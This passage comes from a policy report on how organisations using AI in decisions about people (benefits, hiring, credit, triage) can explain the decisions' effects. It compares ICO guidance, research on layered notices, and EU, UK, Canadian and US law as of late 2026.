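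Simulations are an exception. The ICO points out that some lenders could show applicants the computation and the factors that matter before they apply, so the explanation would be much the same before and after the decision. Similarly, in the 2025 study *Let's Get You Hired*, 20 job seekers uploaded a CV and a job description to a tool that gave them a matching score with reasons. Such a score is a good guide to the result only if it comes from the model the employer uses. A low score could also discourage someone whom a recruiter would have invited, so the tool should make clear how much the software's score counts in the hiring decision.

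### Building the explanation

In *Task 6*, the deployer first gathers the records from earlier stages and decides how much of them the recipient needs. For an impact explanation, these records are mostly the impact assessment and the latest monitoring results. The deployer then returns to the five contextual factors, which affect the order, amount of detail and language.

Deployers who follow the ICO's advice on order could easily make the impact explanation hard to find. In *Task 1*, the ICO tells deployers to prioritise the rationale and responsibility explanations when they design a system, though these need not come first when the deployer addresses the recipient. Its recruitment example mentions the impact explanation among the last types, as something the applicant "may want". An employer that copied this order might put the impact explanation on a second page. But before the decision,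 the employer should usually explain the consequences first, because it has no reasons yet to give for the applicant's result. It can put the reasons first once it has made the decision.

The ICO also wants deployers to treat an explanation as a conversation, in which people can discuss the decision and clarify the explanation with a "competent human being". This reduces overload, because a claimant can ask about her rent without reading about everything else. The agency can also learn about effects it may have missed, such as a landlord's late fee. These conversations need not take much staff time. If one in five of the 10,000 households whose payments the agency suspends each year phoned for ten minutes, the calls would take 333 hours, about nine weeks' work for one official.

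Finally, the ICO encourages deployers to publish general information without waiting for questions, for example in newsletters, leaflets or on a website. The information should cover the benefits and risks of AI, why and where the organisation uses it, whether a human is involved, and whom to contact. The ICO presents this mainly as a way to build trust, which may tempt deployers to write advertisements. ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports a warning in the ICO's 2019 interim report that awareness-raising could just make AI decisions seem normal and overemphasise their benefits. *Task 6* asks deployers to be honest about how AI can go wrong "in your sector", but a deployer could do this by describing other organisations' failures, so it should also publish its own error figures.

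### What to say at each moment

The law sets some of the times when organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions. A deployer can follow a fuller schedule, and can use it for decision support too. The table shows an example schedule for the housing support agency, with invented details.

| Moment | What the agency tells people | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| At any time, in public | Software helps choose which claims to check; what a check involves; the known harms; the latest monitoring results | Plan ahead, ask questions, or campaign for a change |
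| When someone applies | How a check would affect her payments, what data the software will use, and how to reach an official | Correct her record, add payslips, and say if a missed payment would put her home at risk |
| Just before a suspension | The software has flagged her claim, and payments will stop in ten days unless an official clears it first | Send evidence, ask for an urgent review, and warn her landlord |
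| With the decision | Whether payments will stop, why, for how long, and how to challenge this | Challenge the decision, apply to the hardship fund, and budget |
| After a later reassessment | What the agency got wrong or has changed, and whether this may have affected her | Ask the agency to reopen her case or refund late fees |

Some of these moments can coincide. If hiring software ranks applicants as soon as they press "submit", they need to receive all the advance information before they press it. The ICO suggests using the same platform for the advance explanation and the decision, so that people can find both in one place. This would also let a claimant compare what the agency told her beforehand with what it did.

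A deployer should not send everyone a message at every stage. In the example, all claimants would see the notice on the application form, but only those with flagged claims would get the ten-day warning.

### Layers, length and what people read

A layered explanation gives the most important points first and makes further detail available. According to *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, the law firm Hunton & Williams popularised layered privacy notices, which begin with a one-screen overview under standard headings. The ICO recommends layers to avoid "explanation fatigue", and suggests using expandable sections, tabs or links to other pages.

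Most people will not open the further layers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide commissioned by the UK government, reports that 16% of people opened a shopping website's privacy policy. Telling people that it took less than five minutes to read raised this to 34%, and warning them that this was their last chance to read it before signing up raised it to 23%. If applicants behaved the same way, 64 out of 400 would open an employer's second layer, or 136 if they were told how long it took to read.

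Even these rates may be too high. The participants knew they would face questions, and they earned about 10p for each correct answer, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's technical report, *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019). The report also cites other estimates, from under 1% to about 20%. But a claimant may read more carefully about losing her rent money than a shopper reads about data and marketing.

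The experiments also tested how the form of a notice affects understanding. The percentages in the table are the shares of questions people answered correctly, except where the table gives a relative change.

| Change to the notice | Result |
|---|---|
| Added a visible summary in question-and-answer form to a shop's checkout page | Rose from 42% to 58% |
| Added short explanations beside a form as people filled it in (just-in-time notices) | Rose from 42% to 46% |
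| Hid a privacy summary under seven headings that people had to click | Fell from 42% to 40%, which could be chance |
| Put a summary table above a phone contract | Up 7% on points in the table, down 7% on the others |
| Cut a contract from 1,400 words to 700 | No improvement |
| Used simpler words and shorter sentences | No improvement overall, but up 16.9% among people with lower qualifications |

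These results support showing everyone a short summary with a link to more information. They don't support a first layer of headings that people have to expand, although expanding sections are among the ICO's suggestions. The guide says this design reduces understanding, but that is too strong, because the overall fall in the technical report was not statistically significant.

Unexpectedly, the clearest gain with the just-in-time notices was on points they did not emphasise, where scores rose by 10%. The Behavioural Insights Team suspects that the notices made people more careful generally. An employer could still put its warning about career breaks beside the box for employment dates, where the applicant can act on it at once.

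Better understanding may not change what people decide. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to read the privacy policy of a learning website for young children, in one of six formats, and then take a six-question quiz. Parents who saw only plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and 17.4% got at least five answers right, compared with 41.7% of those who also saw timed slides. Results differed across the formats overall, but the difference between slides and plain text was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

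In the three groups where parents could agree regardless of their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz agreed to the policy, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Agreeing to a harmless-looking website in an experiment is an easy choice, so people facing a serious decision might behave differently. But the result is a reason to expect that advance notice will help people prepare more often than it leads them to refuse.

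The first layer should therefore contain whatever a person needs to act. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. Most people would probably not use an offer of human review if it were on a second page. Deciding what belongs in the first layer is still difficult. *Better Together?* (2024) gave novices explanations of an AI system at several levels of detail, and some participants said that the most critical information for them was on the third level.

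The ICO's version of layering puts the priority types of explanation in the first layer and the others further down. It would be better to sort individual points by how much the reader can do with them. The agency's first layer might then include a responsibility point (whom to phone) and leave most of the impact assessment for later:

> We use software to help choose which claims to check. If we check yours, your payments will stop for about three weeks. Four out of five people we check have done nothing wrong. If your earnings vary, please add your last three payslips now. If you could lose your home because of a missed payment, phone us before you send this form.

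The second layer could explain how the agency assessed these effects and give the latest monitoring results, and the third could contain the full assessment. The explanation should also remain available after the claimant sends the form. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), some users hurried through the tutorial for a fairness tool without opening the detailed explanations, and several were overconfident about how well they understood it. Participants valued being able to return to the explanations later.

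Layering can also serve the deployer's interests. The ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* notes that adjusting the information to the audience can prevent fatigue, but also protect intellectual property and make the system harder to game. Fatigue justifies moving a detail to a lower layer, but not omitting it. If the agency withholds how much irregular earnings count towards the score because claimants might misreport them, it should say that it is withholding something and why.

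### Urgent decisions

In urgent cases, the ICO would put the impact explanation and the safety and performance explanation first, but a patient who arrives at a hospital with chest pain cannot study even a good first layer of the explanation. According to Open Legal Blog Archive, some participants in the ICO's early research worried that explanations in health care might be too complex or come at a bad time.

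A triage nurse could tell a patient, "The computer has put you in the less urgent group, so you may wait two hours. Tell me at once if the pain gets worse." This takes a few seconds and tells the patient the main consequence and what to do if his condition changes. The hospital can put general information on its website and in the waiting room, and offer a fuller explanation once the patient is stable. If he is unconscious, staff can speak to his family and explain it to him later.

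Only urgency in the person's own situation can justify shorter notice. A benefits agency's targets are not a reason to give a claimant less notice before suspending a payment.

### Children, languages and formats

The ICO asks deployers to give particular thought to children and vulnerable groups, and to accommodate the needs of the most vulnerable. In its 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, it notes that the same decision may affect a child or vulnerable adult more seriously than someone else. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says an organisation should apply the safeguards to all the decisions unless it can confidently identify such cases. The same approach makes sense for explanations, so a deployer that cannot tell which readers are 14 should write a first layer that a 14-year-old can follow.

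Children who are old enough to understand should be told as well as their parents. If a school uses software to help choose pupils for extra maths lessons, the parents might want to know how long the school keeps their daughter's score, while she might want to know whether she will miss football and whether her friends will find out. She also needs a named teacher to talk to if she thinks the choice is wrong. In child protection, the interests of parents and children can conflict, so the child may need to talk to somebody independent of the family.

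Deployers may also have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people under the Equality Act 2010. *Task 6* allows for explanations in person, on paper or online, and suggests simple graphs and diagrams where they help. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits, with a code that links to the full report in print- and Braille-friendly formats. The card uses large type and strong contrast, and avoids colours and icons that might mean different things in different cultures.

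In a test with 235 people, participants wrote better emails for or against a proposed AI system, and finished sooner, when they had the card instead of a full report. This is good evidence for a short first layer, though participants were judging proposed systems rather than decisions about themselves. The first version of the card also required the reading level of a 16- or 17-year-old, which is too high for many of the people who most need an explanation.

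Translation has to cover people's replies as well as the notices they receive. If a notice is in Polish but the phone line and appeal form are only in English, a Polish-speaking claimant can learn that she may lose three weeks' rent money but may not be able to tell the agency that it has her earnings wrong.

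## What does the law require people to be told about a system's effects?

Many laws require organisations to study the effects of the AI systems they use to make decisions about people. Fewer require them to tell people what those effects are, and hardly any require them to report what they find out later. The rules in the EU, the UK, Canada and the US differ in detail, but four questions bring out most of what matters for an impact explanation:

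1. Must the deployer assess the system's effects?
2. Must it tell the decision recipient about them?
3. Must it tell her before the decision?
4. Must it report the results of later monitoring to her?

The answers also depend on how much of the decision a human makes, because several of these laws apply only to solely automated decisions.

### EU data protection law

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) come closest to requiring an impact explanation. A deployer that makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must give people meaningful information about the logic involved and tell them the "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for them.

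The timing depends on where the data comes from. Article 13 requires the deployer to inform people when it collects data from them, which for a loan or job application is before the decision. Article 14 normally gives a deployer up to a month if it gets the data from someone else, by which time it may already have decided. Article 14 also has exceptions. The tax office that searches bank and property records, for example, might not have to inform the people it is looking for if this would seriously impair its investigations. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information.

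"Envisaged consequences" is a vague phrase. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators interpret it as how the decision might affect the person, and ask for real, tangible examples. They describe a motor insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how customers drive. The insurer explains that dangerous driving may raise their premiums. Its app compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates fast and brakes at the last minute, and gives tips on how to drive better and so pay less.

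The insurer's app covers two parts of an impact explanation: the consequences for the individual and what could lead to a better outcome. But Articles 13 to 15 do not require the insurer to mention effects on anyone else, or to explain how it worked out the effects or how it will monitor them.

The EU's Court of Justice considered Article 15 in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. The court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result. The company must explain in an intelligible way which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that a company could do this by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.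 Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet the requirement. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person can see.

The case was mainly about the logic of a decision, but it also matters for impact explanations, because the ICO and the Turing treat advice on getting a better outcome as part of an impact explanation. After a solely automated decision, people in the EU now have a good legal argument that they should be given a counterfactual or something equally informative. The judgment did not settle how far "envisaged consequences" extend. A lender must presumably tell applicants that it may refuse them, but it is less clear whether it must add that a refusal could make it harder to rent a flat. National regulators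 may help clarify such points, though the Dutch authority's 2026 guidance is still a draft.

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk uses of personal data. These include systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 35 says "based on" automated processing, without the word "solely", so the regulators' 2018 guidelines conclude that it also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

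A DPIA must contain at least four things:

- a description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned to deal with those risks

The benefits agency in the housing support example would therefore have to consider the risk that a mistaken suspension causes a family to lose its home. It could say much less about how the system helps claimants or affects society, because a DPIA is mainly about risks to the people whose data the organisation uses.

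The organisation must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves it much freedom. It must also review the assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. If the agency found that 80 households a year were losing their homes instead of the 58 it forecast, that would surely count as a change in risk.

The GDPR contains no general duty to publish a DPIA or show it to the people it is about, though regulators recommend that organisations consider publishing at least a summary. If a high risk remains even after the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, but does not require it to warn the people who would bear the risk.

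### The UK since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old article prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with narrow exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

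Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a deployer that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. For example, a hospital that wanted software alone to triage patients using their health records would generally need either the patients' explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

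The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), a chapter of the regulator's March draft guidance, lists three points at which deployers must tell people about automated decision-making (ADM).

| Moment | Legal source | What the person learns about effects |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer first collects her data | Right to be informed (Articles 13 and 14) | The significance and envisaged consequences |
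| She asks for her data | Right of access (Article 15) | The same, with information about automated decisions already made about her |
| The deployer makes an automated decision | Safeguards (Article 22C) | The actual impact of that decision |

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that to meet the last duty, a deployer has to give information about the actual outcome, including the factors that contributed to it, rather than just repeat its privacy notice.

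The draft is inconsistent about how binding the duty to explain impact is. As Rijo notes, the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. In its chapter on safeguards, the ICO writes that the information "must" tell people the decision's actual impact, but a few paragraphs later it writes that deployers "should" explain the impact on the person. Article 22C mentions only "information about decisions", not impact, so a deployer could argue that the ICO added the duty itself. That argument would be weak in most cases, because information that leaves out what will happen next does little to help someone decide whether to object.

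The ICO's guidance on privacy notices also gives an incomplete example, in which an online retailer uses software to decide whether customers can buy on credit. The retailer tells customers which data it will analyse, that it will run a soft credit check, and that the result will determine whether it offers credit and on what terms. This explains the use of data well, but it leaves out what a refusal would mean for customers, such as whether they can still pay by card or when they can try again.

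The time limit for responding to a challenge is another weakness. Under the draft, a deployer must act without undue delay and within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. The benefits agency suspends payments for three weeks, so a claimant could challenge a suspension on its first day and lawfully receive a reply after it had ended and her rent was due. The agency should therefore tell her that she can have a review and how long it is likely to take.

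None of the three duties requires a deployer to report its monitoring results. The closest is the rule that a deployer must update its privacy information, and bring the change to people's attention, before it uses their data for a new purpose. A lender would have to tell its customers if it began using its credit score to set overdraft limits, but not if it discovered that the score was leading it to wrongly reject more people than forecast, because its purpose would be the same.

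### The state of the UK guidance and code

The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter reported that the ICO had indicated a summer date for the final version, but the ICO listed publication for "Winter 2026" and on 13 November still described its guidance on AI and ADM as forthcoming. The previous guidance on automated decisions remains available until the final text replaces it, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The previous guidance predates the new articles, so the draft is a better guide to the regulator's thinking, though the final requirements may differ.

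A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the UK government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It has the same powers. Its November report still uses the name "Information Commission's Office".

A statutory code of practice will follow the guidance. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code on AI and ADM, which Arnold & Porter expect to take effect in 2027. Courts and the regulator will have to take the code into account. Breaches of the data protection rules can already lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If its drafters include effects, the code could therefore do more than the 2020 guidance to make deployers explain them.

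### What a human sign-off changes

The special UK duties on automated decision-making (ADM) do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that human should have the power to change a decision in time, understand the system and its limits, and consider the relevant data. They should do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough.

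As a result, applicants for the same job can have different rights. Suppose the retailer's recruiter carefully reads the 40 highest-ranked applications and never opens the other 360. The applicant ranked 212th has received a solely automated rejection and is entitled to information about it and its impact, but the applicant ranked 12th, whom the recruiter turns down after reading her CV, has no such entitlement. Since the retailer can't know in advance which applicants will be rejected automatically, it has to tell all 400 about the envisaged consequences when they apply.

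The benefits agency may be making automated decisions without realising it. If payments stop as soon as the software flags a claim, no human has considered the suspension before it takes effect. Officials check every flagged claim, which makes the system look like decision support, but they decide only whether the claim contains an error. The ICO gives the refusal of housing support as an example of a decision with a legal effect, and stopping payments for three weeks probably qualifies too.

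If an official considers each suspension first, with enough time and authority to refuse it, the suspension is no longer solely automated. The agency then no longer has to give the claimant the special information about logic and consequences, or the Article 22C safeguards. It still has to treat her fairly and transparently and give her ordinary privacy information, such as why it uses her data and how long it keeps it. It also still needs a DPIA, which the ICO confirms is required for other significant decisions based on profiling. The law therefore requires the agency to study the effects of its decision-support system in detail, but does not specifically require it to tell the claimant what it found.

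There is a reasonable case for limiting the special rules to fully automated decisions. The rules exist because nobody has exercised judgement about the person, and a competent official who does so provides some of the missing protection. A claimant whose payments an official stopped without using software would have no right to an impact explanation either, so it may seem odd to give her one just because the official consulted a score.

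But the claimant needs to know about the missed rent in all of these cases. Software also has effects that one official's judgement does not, because a model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims and no single official would see the pattern. The rule gives deployers an incentive to add a human to the process so that they can avoid explaining consequences, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that human's involvement is meaningful. The distinction seems defensible for the right to human intervention, which makes little sense if a human has already decided, but hard to justify for information about consequences.

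The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap for scores in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A German credit agency had supplied a score, and a bank had decided whether to lend. The agency argued that it had made no decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get a proper explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. A deployer in the EU that nearly always follows a supplier's ranking can't safely assume that signing off on the decisions itself removes the GDPR duties.

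UK courts may consider that judgment but do not have to follow it. UK law does require deployers to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether a human was meaningfully involved. Article 22D also lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define meaningful involvement for particular cases or add to the safeguards. They could use this power to reduce the gap, or to widen it by declaring that a light form of review is enough.

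### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds rights for people subject to decision support. It sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists many systems used for recruitment, access to public benefits, credit scoring and emergency triage. A listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a deployer can't use this exception for software that scores applicants or claimants.

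Article 26 requires deployers to tell people if a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. A recital, which explains the Act but is not binding, adds that people should be told the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and their right to an explanation, but it does not mention the consequences of those decisions. A notice that read "We use AI to rank applications" would largely satisfy Article 26, but an applicant would learn almost nothing from it about how her rank will affect her.

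The Act's main provision on effects is Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe:

- how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
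- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The Article 27 assessment is closer than a DPIA to the material for an impact explanation, because it starts with the people affected and ends with what happens when things go wrong. The deployer has to update it if any of these details change. But Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The benefits agency and the lender would therefore have to do the assessment, but the retailer would not, even though its hiring software is high-risk.

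A deployer sends the results to the regulator that supervises the market, not to the people affected. In most cases, public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, so a claimant who knows where to look could read some of the agency's findings.

The rules on monitoring are similar. Under Article 72, the company that supplies a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies with the Act. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, pass information to the supplier, and report serious risks to the authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the monitoring requirements among those that lawmakers revised in 2026. None of these duties requires anyone to inform the decision recipient. If the supplier of the retailer's software found that it was rejecting carers,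 the retailer and the regulator might hear about it, but the carers would have no right to be told.

Article 86 covers individual decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system on the list. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is not limited to "solely automated" decisions, so the applicant ranked 12th would have the same right as the one ranked 212th.

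This right closes the gap for explanations of how a decision was made, but only partly for explanations of impact, because it covers the decision and not its consequences. It arises only after the decision, on request, and only for someone who already believes the decision has harmed her. An applicant who never learns that software ranked her is unlikely to ask, so even the modest notice under Article 26 is important.

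### When the AI Act's rules apply

Most people can't use these rights yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, the rules will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

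The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Lawmakers postponed notices and impact assessments along with everything else, although these depend much less on technical standards than a model's accuracy or security does.

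The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. However, both concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably be told that no hiring software is legally high-risk until December 2027.

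Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under Article 111(2) for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules generally apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the new date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The grace period could discourage improvements. For example, if monitoring showed that a hiring model treated carers unfairly, a supplier might hesitate to redesign it because the redesign could bring the whole system under the Act.

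### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the source of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, applies to most federal departments. It covers decision support as well as automated decisions, so its duties still apply when a human signs off on the decision. A department must publish the results of its assessment before the system goes into production, and review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

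For individual decisions, the Directive also requires departments to give notice beforehand that an automated system will make or support the decision, and to explain afterwards how and why they reached it. How much they must say depends on the system's impact level.

Together, the two duties do not ensure that clients are told directly about the system's effects. The published assessment describes these effects, but clients have to find it. The notice that reaches clients is about the use of automation and need not repeat the effects. A department could easily fix this by putting the two or three most important findings into the notice, with a link to the rest.

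Canada also goes further than the other jurisdictions on monitoring. Departments must monitor outcomes for unintended results and publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. This public reporting is limited, however. The benefits agency could truthfully report that its software finds 2,000 errors a year instead of 800 without mentioning the families who lost their homes, because preventing homelessness was not the software's objective.

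### The United States

The US has no general federal law on explaining AI-assisted decisions, so a person's rights depend on where she lives and who makes the decision.

California has the most detailed rules on telling people in advance. Regulations from its privacy agency took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology. These rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Before using the technology for such a decision, a business must give people a "pre-use notice" that states the specific purpose of the use and their rights to opt out and get further information. The notice must also explain which kinds of personal data affect the output, what the output is, how the business uses it in the decision, and what happens to people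 who opt out.

The last item is unusual, and it is useful because a job applicant could learn from it whether opting out means a recruiter reads her CV or she waits another month. In some cases the business may offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. The notice does not have to cover the consequences of the decision, or the harms the business found in the risk assessment that the regulations also require. The business gives the regulator information about that assessment but does not have to publish it.

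California's rules also leave a gap for decision support. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a human knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the UK's, and the retailer's recruiter would fail it for the same 360 applicants.

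Colorado has moved away from requiring impact assessments. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry them out every year, but the state delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, before the main duties took effect. Under the new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, deployers will have to tell people when they use a system that materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. After an adverse outcome, they will have 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and to explain how to correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

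The material influence test covers many decision-support systems that California's rules leave out. But without a duty to assess a system's effects, a deployer may have little to tell people beyond the fact that it used software.

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a human reviews that output. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring for adverse effects. They must also consult users and the public, and give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate.

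The memorandum's predecessor, M-24-10, required agencies to notify people individually when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. The memorandum does not include this duty. An American whose benefits stop may therefore be able to appeal AI's role in the decision without having been told that AI was involved. An agency can still choose to tell her, and other laws may require it to give reasons for the decision, but under the memorandum the impact assessment and monitoring results stay largely inside the agency.

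### The laws compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Covers decision support" means that the duties remain when a human is meaningfully involved.

| Rules | Must the deployer assess effects? | Must it tell the person about them? | Before the decision? | Must it report monitoring to her? | Covers decision support? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Yes, in a DPIA | Yes, the envisaged consequences | Usually | No | The DPIA does; the duty to tell people mostly does not | In force |
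| UK GDPR | Yes, in a DPIA | Yes, the envisaged consequences and, in the draft guidance, the actual impact | Usually for the first, no for the second | No | The DPIA does; the duty to tell people does not | In force; final guidance pending, code expected in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Public bodies and services, credit, and life and health insurance | No, only that the system is in use and, on request, its role in the decision | Yes for workers; no fixed time for others | No | Yes | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
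| Canada's directive | Yes | Only through the published assessment | Yes | No, but departments publish results against programme objectives | Yes | In force for federal departments |
| California's regulations | Yes, in a risk assessment | Partly: how the output is used, and what happens after an opt-out | Yes | No | No | In force; existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No | No, only that the system is in use and, after an adverse outcome, its role | Notice before, explanation after | No | Yes, if the system materially influences the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
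| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for the decision | In force for federal agencies |

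## Do affected people want this information, and does it help them?

The law seldom requires a full impact explanation, so deployers that write one usually choose to, and they should know whether it helps anyone. People may ask about a system's effects, understand the answer, act on it, or see the process as fairer because of it, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a claimant who never asked about payment suspensions may welcome a warning about them, and one who misreads the warning may still think the agency was decent to send it.

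### The citizens' juries of 2019

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute based their guidance partly on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and then vote. The juries met for five days each in February 2019, in Manchester and Coventry, and each had 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. For each of four uses of AI, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. Their *Project explAIn Interim report* describes system A as 75% accurate with a full explanation, B as 85% accurate with a partial one, and C as 95% accurate with none. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors, as reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

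| Use of AI | Thought an explanation very or fairly important | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 24 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors mostly wanted the right answer quickly. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". In hiring and criminal justice, they wanted explanations so that people could do better next time, challenge a decision or check it for bias. The two juries disagreed about hiring, though, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing system B and the Manchester jurors splitting equally between the three systems.

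All these votes were about explaining a system's reasoning. System A's explanation let people trace the reasoning from start to finish, while system B's listed which factors mattered but not how. The organisers did not ask jurors what else an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when people should get it. Jurors cited effects as reasons for their votes. For example, they favoured accuracy in kidney matching because a poor match could harm the patient and waste an organ that might have helped someone else. Such a vote does not show whether a juror would want the hospital to tell her about the risk of a poor match.

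The votes for system C are therefore not evidence against impact explanations. A hospital could choose the most accurate system and still tell patients what happens after a mistaken diagnosis, because it can describe the consequences without knowing how the model reasons. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute likewise suggest that people willing to go without an explanation of the reasoning may still want other information, such as how the system was verified.

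The way the organisers posed the choice may also have favoured accuracy. With system C, five people in every 100 get a wrong result and no explanation, and the scenarios encouraged jurors to think about the other 95. Some industry representatives who discussed the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being one of the five. The witnesses also differed between scenarios, as jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity for the health scenarios, but from people who would use the system for the other two.

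*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also found that people put accuracy first. Participants read that more accurate AI is often less explainable, then used a sliding scale to trade accuracy against explainability. As with the juries, the study measured how much people value knowing a system's reasoning when that means giving up accuracy, which an impact explanation does not require.

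### What people ask when they can choose

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI and let them decide what to ask. The participants included job seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm designed to predict the job prospects of people registered with Austria's public employment agency, which never put it into live use. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people's movement and sleep. Each participant could question a researcher for 30 minutes before voting on whether to adopt the system.

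| Category | Number of questions | What people asked about |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | The factors it considers, what it can do, its errors and limits |
| Usage | 89 | How it works day to day, how it fits into the organisation, whether anyone can correct it |
| Context | 69 | Why the organisation wants it, who is responsible, what will follow from it |
| Data | 43 | Where the data comes from, and whether it is correct and safe |

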